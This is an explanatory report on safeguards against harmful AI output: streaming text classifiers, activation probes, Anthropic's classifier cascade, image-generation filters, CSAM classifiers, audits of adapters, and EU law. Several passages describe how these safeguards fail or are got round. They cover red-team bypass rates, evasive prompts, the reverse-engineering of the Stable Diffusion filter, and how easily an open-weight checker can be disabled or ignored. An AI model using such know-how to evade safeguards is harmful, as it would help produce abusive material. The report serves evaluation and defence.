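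False-alarm rates of 7% or 9% would be too high for ordinary traffic. If 0.2% of a million daily requests were abusive, a 7.41% rate would interrupt about 74,000 harmless answers to stop at most 2,000 abusive ones. The rate on ordinary traffic would be lower, probably much lower, because safety benchmarks are full of harmless text about dangerous subjects, but operators can't tell how much lower from any of the benchmark scores.

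### Flagging the prompt instead of the reply

Yu and colleagues count a harmful reply as caught if SentGuard flags it within the first two chunks, even if the harmful part comes later. If most harmful prompts in a benchmark get harmful replies, a check that ignores the replies and guesses from the prompt will therefore look accurate and fast.

Lenin and colleagues at Astroware AI tested for this shortcut in the first version of their own token-level check. They used 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. A check that responds to the text should flag only the harmful one. Theirs did so in 13.9% of pairs, flagged both replies in 45.8%, and flagged neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began, but this is weak evidence that it could predict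 harm, because it also flagged so many of the harmless replies.

The problem came from the training data. Of about 145,000 unsafe replies in the first training set, only 2.2% contained any harmless text before the harm, so the check had few examples from which to learn when a reply becomes harmful.

For the second round of training, Lenin and colleagues generated 106,000 replies in matched pairs, and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. They had learned that the pairing was essential from an earlier attempt, in which they relabelled 19,000 borderline replies as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. False alarms halved, but the share of harmful replies that the check caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the check had learned to treat whole subjects as safe.

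The final HaloGuard 2.0 averages the weights of the first model and the retrained one. It has under a billion parameters, and its mean F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, slightly above the best response-level check in the comparison. It still flagged 14.3% of harmless replies and missed 19.5% of harmful ones. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Lenin and colleagues designed the second training set around errors on the same six benchmarks, though they screened out the benchmark texts themselves. When they chose the thresholds on half of the benchmark data and tested on the other half, the mean F1 was 83.3, but this tests only the thresholds, because the training had already drawn on errors from both halves.

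Averaging the weights also brought back part of the original weakness. In an earlier round of the same work, the retrained model alone scored 72.6% on recognising the onset of harm, while the averaged model scored 47.6%. The averaged model had the higher benchmark F1, 81.0 against 76.3. An operator choosing by F1 would therefore have picked the model that was worse at noticing when a reply turns harmful, which is the reason for checking during generation.

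SentGuard's training data included harmless openings of harmful replies, labelled "safe", which should discourage the shortcut. Yu and colleagues did not run a matched-pair test, so it is hard to say how much of SentGuard's early detection comes from the reply.

### Reading the model's activations

All of the checks so far are separate models that process the text again from the beginning. A cheaper approach uses numbers that the generating model has already computed. As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of intermediate values, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

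$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Running the probe requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who only receives text from a hosted model cannot add one.

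Cunningham and colleagues had labels only for complete conversations, which leads to the 50% problem described earlier. Their solution changes how much each token counts in training. The weight of a token grows exponentially with the probe's harm score $\bar z_t$ at that point:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If a harmful conversation has a harmless opening, the probe can give the opening low scores with almost no penalty, because low-scoring tokens have almost no weight. In a harmless conversation, one confident false flag gets most of the weight, so the penalty is heavy. This suits streaming, where a single flag blocks everything after it. The score $\bar z_t$ is an average over 16 tokens in training and a running average that gives recent tokens more weight in use.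 Removing either the weighting by score or the averaging made the probe worse.

On about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract forbidden information, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. This is because the two separate classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe more often made different ones.

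### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier on prompts and another on replies as they streamed. In tests on 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both figures are high for a service with millions of users, most of whom never ask about anything the classifiers guard against.

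The later system is a two-stage cascade. The probe, which takes little compute, scores every conversation as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier that needs more compute also examines the conversation, and the final score is weighted 55% probe and 45% classifier. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a high probe score only triggers the second stage, never a refusal.

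Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The "exchange classifier" is a single classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. A serious bypass is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Real traffic refused | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
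| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. If the previous generation used about as much compute as the 2025 system, the cascade with the probe adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. An operator who might have dropped a safeguard that added 24% to save money has little reason to drop this one.

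The probe did not reduce false refusals. The exchange classifier and the cascade of two separate classifiers both refused less often than the final system, which had a refusal rate of 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare that rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but the previous-generation system in their own comparison was already down to 0.073%. The 0.05% also includes justified refusals, so the rate of false refusals must be somewhat lower.

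The robustness figures are based on few bypasses. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one serious bypass. No tester found one method that worked on all eight questions. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would produce about 3.7 bypasses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is therefore probably harder to bypass than the previous generation, but the data are not enough to rank it against the other two.

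These tests all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not abusive content. The method should work for abuse too, since developers can train a probe on any labelled examples, but the 0.05% figure may not hold. Few people discuss nerve agents with a chatbot, and those who do use a specialised vocabulary. Harassing or sexually abusive text uses ordinary words that novelists, victims and moderators also use for legitimate reasons. Far more harmless text would therefore score close to the threshold of a check for abuse.

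The other experiments are more relevant to abuse but don't measure it separately. StreamSafe has a category for sexual content and a broad one for "unethical acts", which includes hate speech, harassment and threats, but the published detection rates combine all eight of its categories. HaloGuard 2.0 treats an insult or a slur as safe if the reply gives no practical help with causing harm, so its F1 of 83.6 doesn't measure how well it detects verbal abuse.

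### Labels made by other models

Most of the labels in these experiments came from other models. Three moderation tools and a language model produced many of the FineHarm labels. For the Qwen3Guard checks, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), classifiers trained on one half of the data voted on the labels for the other half, and a larger Qwen model then corrected errors. Mishra and colleagues had a Gemini model label all 41,944 of their replies. When a new check agrees with such labels, it may have detected the harm or may have learned the labelling model's errors. If the labelling model does not recognise a kind of abuse, that abuse counts as harmless in both training and testing, so a check that misses it is scored as correct.

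Using human labels would not remove all the uncertainty, because people disagree about what is harmful. Two people checked 1,050 of the replies in Mishra and colleagues' study, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. The Gemini model's labels matched the first person's more often than the second person's did. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their check made on benchmarks. They attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to policy differences. They had some incentive to blame the benchmarks because they were judging their own product, but the amount of disagreement is plausible.

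Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for such cases, and the operator decides whether to treat them as safe or unsafe. On one benchmark of prompts, treating them as safe raised the F1 of the largest response-level model from 68.8 to 81.3, but on another it lowered the score from 91.4 to 76.0. The model was the same, so the difference came from how each benchmark defines harm. These changes are much larger than the two or three points that separate the leading checks, so those smaller differences do not mean much.

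### Who runs the check

In all of these experiments, the researchers ran the check and stopped the reply when it triggered. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a streaming check that needs no token-level labels, states the usual scoring rule that a reply counts as unsafe if the check triggers at any time. In practice, something has to act on the trigger. Lenin and colleagues say HaloGuard 2.0 provides a signal, and the application decides whether to stop the stream, replace the rest of the reply, or let it finish and send it for review.

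Attackers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's cascade and bypassed it once in 198,000 attempts, but they only had user access, so this result doesn't measure how hard the check is to remove. HaloGuard 2.0 is free to download, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home could use it to stop abusive replies within a few tokens. They could also set up the program to disregard HaloGuard's signal, in which case HaloGuard would keep scoring every token but wouldn't stop any replies.

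## Experiments on checking generated images

The best-known early checker for generated images ran only on the finished picture. Later researchers have tried to intervene sooner, either by changing the picture as it forms or by stopping its generation.

### The original Stable Diffusion checker

Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, goes through the code of the optional checker in Hugging Face's Diffusers library. The checker first passes the picture to CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a caption with similar content get similar lists. It then compares the picture's embedding $e$ with 17 stored embeddings, each of which stands for an unwanted concept. The measure is cosine similarity:

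$$\cos(e, c_i) = \frac{e \cdot c_i}{\lVert e \rVert\, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, and the program replaces the picture with a black one if the similarity exceeds the threshold for any of them.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this made-up example uses three. Suppose the picture's embedding is (2, 1, 2), the concept's is (1, 2, 2), and the threshold is 0.85. Multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results gives 8. Both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. This is above the threshold, so the user gets a black picture. A picture with the embedding (2, 2, −1) has a similarity of 4/9, or about 0.44, and passes.

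The code also has a separate list of "special care" concepts. A match with one of these lowers the 17 ordinary thresholds by 0.01 but doesn't itself block the picture. In the example, the program would then block a picture with a similarity of 0.845. A developer can make the whole filter stricter in the same way, but according to a comment in the code, this will block more harmless pictures.

Boykis got a black square when trying to make a picture of dolphins. The reason couldn't be found in the filter's code, which stores the concepts as embeddings without names. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" where the description and the developer's name should be. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out what the filter covered and found that it was meant to block sexual content but did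 not check for violence and gore.

### Steering the picture away from unwanted content

A checker that can only black out pictures can leave users without a usable result even when they never asked for anything explicit. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues had Stable Diffusion make 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using a prompt consisting of the country's name and the word "body". On average, 35% of the pictures contained explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. They attributed this to the training data, which came from the web with little filtering.

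Their remedy, also from 2022, changes the picture while the model is making it. It builds on a standard technique called classifier-free guidance, in which the network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt $p$ and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference, so that the picture follows the prompt more closely:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

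Here $z_t$ is the unfinished picture in its compressed form, and $s_g$ sets the strength of the guidance. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, using a text $S$ that describes what the picture should not contain. The default text is a list of 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity" and "child abuse". The program subtracts a correction $\gamma$ from the pull of the prompt:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

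The factor $\mu$ limits the correction to the parts of the picture that the prompt is moving towards the unwanted content. The program calculates $\mu$ separately for each number in $z_t$ and sets it to zero wherever the estimate for the prompt exceeds the estimate for $S$ by at least a small threshold. The program can also skip the correction in the first few steps, which determine the overall composition, so that only details change.

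Safe Latent Diffusion reduces explicit content but doesn't eliminate it. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, counts nudity violations under different methods. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 252. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this to 185 at its weak setting, 160 at medium and 80 at strong. These totals include bellies, feet and armpits. The count for genitals, buttocks, anuses and female breasts alone fell from 116 to 25 at the strong setting.

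Schramowski and colleagues reported no harm to overall image quality, but researchers at Alibaba warn in *InGuard* (2026) that the method can disturb harmless pictures. It also adds a third network pass to the usual two, so each step takes roughly 50% more computation, even when the picture is harmless. The method depends on the operator choosing to use it. On Lexica, a public image site, Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts that the original checker would have blocked, and the site produced the pictures, apparently without restriction.

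### Detecting unwanted content before the picture is finished

Another approach stops generating a picture, rather than altering it, if it seems to be turning into something forbidden. This is possible because the early steps determine much of the final picture. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes that a picture largely keeps the characteristics it acquired in the early steps even if the prompt changes later.

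In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers made for finished pictures did little better than guessing on the noisy images from early in generation. Researchers have therefore tried classifying the network's internal features (Wukong) or its noise estimates (*Seeing It Before It Happens*, 2025) instead.

FlowGuard checks a rough preview of the unfinished picture, because decoding the picture properly at every step would be slow. Yang and colleagues replaced the decoder with a linear formula, which they could fit from only 100 examples. The previews are 128 pixels square, and making them took 0.2 seconds instead of 8.1. A filter removes the finest detail, where much of the noise is, and a classifier judges what remains. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on clean pictures first and gradually moved to noisier ones. Each image model needs its own formula, but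 one classifier can serve them all, and Yang and colleagues tested it with nine models.

The strongest published results come from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. Their detector, CSTI, exploits the fact that guidance already runs the network with and without the prompt. It takes the activations from one layer in both runs and subtracts one set from the other:

$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

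The difference shows how the prompt is changing the picture at step $t$. CSTI summarises each channel of $D_t$ by its average and its root mean square. The average alone can miss a large effect if positive and negative values cancel out, and the root mean square measures the size of the effect but not its direction. With both, CSTI caught 94.5% of unsafe prompts in the tests, compared with 85.9% with the average alone and 82.6% with the root mean square alone.

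CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and a linear classifier turns them into a risk score $s$. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each image model and each kind of content, using 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones. None of the examples were prompts designed to evade filters. To set the threshold, they scored another 200 harmless prompts and calculated

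$$p_{\text{safe}}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless prompts scoring at least } s}{200 + 1}$$

CSTI stops the picture if at most 14 of the 200 harmless prompts scored as high, which corresponds to a cutoff of 0.075.

Li and colleagues then tested CSTI on six collections of prompts for nudity and two for violence, including many prompts written to get past filters. To compare it with six other detectors, they set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

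| Image model | Unsafe prompts caught by CSTI | Best of the other detectors | Time saved on a stopped picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9% | 90.8% | 70.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.8% | 87.1% | 70.2% |
| SDXL | 94.8% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4% | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| Z-Image | 95.8% | 79.8% | 62.2% |

A text classifier that checked only the prompt caught about 25%. CSTI's worst result was 78%, on one collection of evasive prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5. After Li and colleagues adapted CSTI using 200 harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden ones, it raised false alarms on 5.3% of prompts of that kind with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with 3.5. The comparison leaves out FlowGuard and InGuard, so CSTI may not be the best detector available. CSTI also compares against a second run that guidance provides. If an image model runs without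 guidance, CSTI would need extra computation to produce one.

### What the early detectors save

The 61–72% saving applies only to the pictures that CSTI stops. Suppose again that a service gets a million requests a day and 0.2% are abusive. CSTI would stop about 1,900 of the 2,000 abusive requests, which would save little more than 0.1% of the service's total computing time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also stop about 50,000 harmless pictures. A service could set a much stricter threshold, or it could give up the saving and use the early score only to choose which finished pictures to check more closely, as Anthropic's cascade does with text.

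For CSAM there is a better reason to stop generation early, because a check on the finished image runs only after the provider's machine has made illegal material.

It is also unclear how much CSTI detects about the picture rather than the prompt. Li and colleagues scored it on whether it stopped unsafe prompts, and they intended it to do so even when the picture would have been harmless. Alibaba's researchers measured how often prompts from several of the same collections produced pornographic images on newer models. For the MMA-Diffusion collection, the rate on Z-Image-Turbo was 11%, while CSTI stopped 93% of the collection's prompts on the closely related Z-Image. The models and samples aren't identical, but many of the stopped pictures would probably have been harmless. HaloGuard's developers used matched pairs of replies to find that their text check relied on the prompt as a shortcut.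 A similar test for images could run one borderline prompt from many random starting points and measure whether the detector stops only the runs that produce harmful images.

InGuard's own mid-generation check comes closer to judging the picture, since it uses the forecast of the finished image described earlier. When it stops a picture, it avoids 50–55.6% of the steps. The rest of the system works before generation starts. A classifier grades each prompt as unsafe, risky or benign. InGuard refuses the unsafe prompts and adjusts the embeddings of the risky ones, so that the user may still get an acceptable picture. Across five open-weight models, the complete system had a safety rate of 97.9–98.8%, and it interfered with harmless requests 57.5–73.5% less than a conventional pair of checks on the prompt and the finished picture. Those figures don't show how much the mid-generation check contributed.

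Hosted image generators remain vulnerable too. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that the security company White Circle obtained forbidden explicit images in about 13% of attempts on OpenAI and Google models in autumn 2026. White Circle also found the companies' newest models considerably easier to get past. OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 had put the figure for sexual content at 0.52%, so the result depends heavily on who writes the prompts.

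### OpenAI's classifier for CSAM

Detecting nudity is not enough to identify CSAM, and most developers cannot lawfully collect examples to train a classifier. Services have therefore relied heavily on hash matching, which compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abusive images. This works well for old material, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. OpenAI was already using hash matching to find known images and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to find new ones among uploads.

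The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for new material, which it developed with NCMEC. The classifier scores images for visual signs of abuse, and moderators use the scores to decide what to review first. A separate signal indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, OpenAI calls it the first widely available CSAM classifier with such a signal.

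Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build a classifier of this kind. Developers can train it on real CSAM, with the help of an organisation legally allowed to hold the material, or combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The second method avoids handling illegal images but misses abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. The choice of method affects which victims a classifier misses, so an overall accuracy figure is of limited use unless the method is also reported.

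El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the images the classifier flagged in real use as new CSAM. OpenAI estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 100 images, the new one would flag 52. If the 72% figure applied to those, about 37 would be CSAM and 15 would not. The old tool would have found the same 37 among 63 false alarms, so reviewers using the new one would have about 48 fewer false alarms to look at.

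UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* describes the 48% as a reduction in false flags only, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that a flagged image is now about twice as likely to be abusive. If the number of abusive images found stays the same, doubling their share of flagged images means halving the total number of flags, which is what the other reports describe.

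None of these figures measures how much CSAM the classifier misses. It found as many abusive images as the old tool, but the old tool may have missed many, and reviewers never see an image that both tools miss. The 72% would fall on a platform where CSAM is rarer, because the same rate of false alarms would produce more false flags for each correct one.

OpenAI says that people must review the classifier's results. More than a quarter of its flags were unconfirmed, so reporting or banning someone on the score alone would be reckless. Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI will not give it to individual developers who lack training in reviewing such material.

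If someone generates an image at home and uploads it to a platform that uses the classifier, the classifier can flag the image whichever model produced it. This makes the classifier more useful against private operators than a check inside the image generator, although it can only flag an image after someone has tried to share it.

### Testing a model without making an image

Platforms that host image models have to find dangerous ones before people download them. Most of the uploads that worry them are LoRA adapters, small files that adjust an existing model to produce a particular style, person or kind of content. Offenders have made adapters for generating CSAM, some targeting particular children. Testers usually find out what an adapter does by running it and looking at the images. Generating CSAM this way would be a crime in the United States and several other countries, even for a tester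 with good intentions.

In July 2026, researchers at MIT and Thorn announced a method that avoids the problem. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, call it Gaussian probing. They load the adapter into its base model, feed in random noise with no prompt, and run the denoising steps. As the model runs, they record activations from its middle layers, but they never convert the result into a picture. They average the activations over the steps and then over all $m$ samples of noise:

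$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar H(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_j$ is one sample of noise, and $\bar H$ is the average over the steps. The resulting list of numbers summarises how the adapter changes the model's computation. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose purpose is known, then labels the new adapter. The researchers chose not to search for inputs that would make the classifier more accurate, because the search might find inputs that generate CSAM, and the law might treat the search as intent to generate it.

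Adapters for adult content on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, tend to have more training steps and larger files than others, so a classifier like this could score well by detecting those differences without learning to recognize adult content. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared their method, Gaussian probing, with a classifier that reads the adapter's weights directly. Both separated adult adapters from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful adapter a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 would be guessing. After the researchers made a superficial change to the test files, the weight-based classifier's AUROC fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.94.

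For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers access to adapters specialised for CSAM. There were 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Gaussian probing identified all of them. Its highest false-alarm rate was on FLUX.1-dev, where it labelled 4.2% of ordinary adapters as CSAM. It also flagged a few adult adapters, but some of these may not be mistakes because their makers could have included CSAM in the training data.

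The press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, calls the method 100 percent accurate at identifying these adapters. That is true of the sample, but the sample is small. Even if the method missed 15% of CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it would have about a 5% chance of catching all 18 in the sample. For the 74 FLUX.1-dev adapters, a miss rate of about 4% would give the same chance of catching them all. Suriyakumar and colleagues say their results show that the adapters can be told apart under current conditions, and that they are not claiming near-perfect detection in practice.

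False alarms would be the larger practical problem. If a platform received 100,000 harmless adapters a month, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 1,000 of them. Moderators cannot resolve doubtful cases by generating a picture, so they would have to rely on the description, the sample images and whatever they know about the uploader. Screening would still be far better than waiting for reports, which Civitai has had to rely on to find harmful models.

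*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes an audit that takes less compute because it doesn't run the model. It extracts the main directions in which an adapter changes the weights, and can recover what the adapter's training images depicted. Reading weights directly failed in Suriyakumar and colleagues' test, but this version may be more robust because multiplying all of a layer's changes by the same number doesn't change their directions. A platform could run it on every upload and use Gaussian probing only on suspicious ones.

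Gaussian probing looks for adapters trained directly on abusive material, so it can miss a model that gained the ability to produce such material in some other way. It also needs a platform that is willing to run it, so an adapter that someone trains at home and passes to a friend never goes through an audit.

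## Licences and laws that restrict abusive generation

Someone who trains a Stable Diffusion adapter at home to produce CSAM breaches the model's licence. In the United Kingdom, making the adapter will also be a crime once ministers bring a new offence into force. A licence or a law gives others grounds to act against the operator, but it does not block the training itself, so it is of little use unless someone detects the breach.

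### What model licences require

A licence lets other people copy and use a model's weights on certain conditions. Stability AI and its research partners released Stable Diffusion under an "ethical use license", as Stability AI (2023) called it in a document for a congressional hearing. Open RAIL licences let anyone use a model and pass it on, but restrict what they may do with it. One of them, the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, traces its wording to the licence for BLOOM, an open-weight language model.

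An attachment to the licence lists the restrictions. According to the copy in AlphaNeural's *"Attachment A" from Stable Diffusion's original license*, users agree not to break any law with the model, not to exploit or harm minors, and not to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". The list doesn't mention intimate images, so someone who makes one of a former partner breaches the licence only if that counts as harassment or is illegal where they live.

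Anyone who alters the model has to keep these restrictions. In an example from SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, a company that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and distributes the result must include the same list of prohibited uses. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, a later version for SDXL, explains that the restrictions exist so that the licensor can enforce the licence if someone misuses the model. They are not meant to prevent misuse technically.

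Meta's licences for its Llama language models work similarly. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* incorporates a separate list of prohibited uses. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 prohibits sexual violence, terrorism and the creation of child exploitation material, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats these prohibitions. Licensees agree not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for any of these purposes, so a company that runs a Llama chatbot also has to consider how its customers use it. This clause comes close to requiring safeguards but does not specify any.

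Meta's policy also prohibits failing to report CSAM. This rule makes sense for a company that finds the material in its customers' chats. On a private computer, the only person who could report the material is usually the one who generated it.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers and public bodies to ask for permission if the policy prohibits something they need to do. Meta can waive only its own terms, so its permission would not make it lawful to generate CSAM for a test.

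The most specific terms come from Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Businesses that run certain FLUX weights on their own machines accept Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, and there is an EU version, Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*. Clause 4 in both gives the licensee a choice:

- run and maintain content filters that prevent unlawful or infringing output, or
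- have the output reviewed before distributing or displaying it, whether publicly or not.

The second option covers only images that the company distributes or displays. A company that generates images and only stores them could argue that it has nothing to review, although the terms still require it to obey the law.

According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, developers who use the company's hosted service can adjust its filter for gore but cannot adjust or remove the ones for CSAM and NCII. Software on the company's servers enforces this rule. The company also released weights for a version of the same model under a non-commercial licence, which people who download the weights only promise to follow.

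Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License* is meant to extend that promise to everyone who later receives the model. Anyone who passes on the model must include a copy of the licence, and the recipient's rights come directly from Black Forest Labs. In principle, the company therefore has a claim against any recipient who breaks the licence, even one it has never heard of.

A licensor can use such a claim only if it learns about the breach, for example from published abusive images, a former employee, or an altered model on a public site. It can then terminate the licence and sue, which is a serious threat to an identifiable business with assets. An anonymous uploader has much less to fear, and somebody who makes CSAM already risks prison, so the licence adds very little deterrence. Some open-weight models are released under general software licences such as Apache 2.0, which lists no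 prohibited uses.

### Rules on sites that host models

A site that distributes other people's models can enforce its rules more easily than a licensor can. It stores the files on its own servers, so it can inspect them, delete them and close uploaders' accounts without going to court. Civitai bans sexual content involving minors, and in May 2025, after pressure from a payment processor, it also stopped hosting models made to reproduce real people's likenesses.

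Such a rule binds only people who want to use that site, and if the site deletes a model, the uploader can try another site with looser rules. The host also has to recognise a forbidden model without generating a test image, which Gaussian probing is meant to do.

### The EU ban and its test for missing safeguards

The EU's ban on AI systems for NCII and CSAM has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added it to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced the ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament put forward an equivalent. The European Commission had not proposed the ban.

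The ban on NCII covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other ban covers CSAM as existing EU law defines it. Neither ban covers written threats, harassment or extremist text.

The EU ban on sexualised deepfakes defines intimate imagery fairly narrowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, traces the ban to the outcry over Grok, X's chatbot, which for a time let users make sexualised pictures of real people. One picture showed Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. But the Regulation's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, exclude partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so an app that could make only pictures like that one would probably be legal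 under the ban.

For providers, meaning those who put a system on the market or into service under their own name, there are two ways to break the rule. The first is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The second applies to systems with other purposes, and it has two conditions:

- The forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and getting it does not take "significant technical modification".
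- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards that reliably prevent such output and correct misuse that people observe or report.

For a general image generator, liability depends on whether safeguards are missing, so a provider does not break the law merely because a determined user once got a forbidden picture out of its system. An app designed to undress people without their consent is illegal whatever filters it has. An earlier draft from the Parliament was more lenient, and Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update* describes its exemption for any developer or user who had implemented effective safety measures.

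The recitals' examples of suitable measures include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and systems for detecting abuse. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. If an app is meant for intimate images of real people, the provider also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

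Data cleaning and refusal training are the only safeguards that carry over to downloaded weights, but open-weight developers must still comply with the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, which its open-source exception does not cover. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its system. The recitals mention open-source release as a factor to take into account, which gives these developers some leeway. A developer who cannot recall a model presumably does not have to, but might have to publish a corrected version.

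It is unclear how much work counts as a "significant technical modification". Running Stable Diffusion without its optional safety checker takes no skill, so a developer with no other safeguard would struggle to argue that the checker is adequate. Training an adapter on abusive pictures looks more like a significant modification, but it has become easy enough that a regulator could disagree. The Commission may settle this in its guidelines. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

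It is also unclear whether the ban covers weights published on their own. The ban applies to AI "systems", and under the AI Act's recitals a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights could therefore argue that it has not placed a system on the market. But the reference to open-source releases suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to cover at least some of them.

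Deployers, the people and companies that use a system, break the rule only if they use it for the purpose of making the forbidden material. This includes getting round a safeguard for that purpose, but not producing the material by accident or doing lawful work with a system that should have had better safeguards. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The ban therefore doesn't cover a man who uses AI at home to make intimate pictures of a colleague for himself, although national criminal law may still apply to him, and almost certainly does if the pictures are CSAM.

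Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The Brussels Times reported that on the ban's first day, the Commission also used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services.

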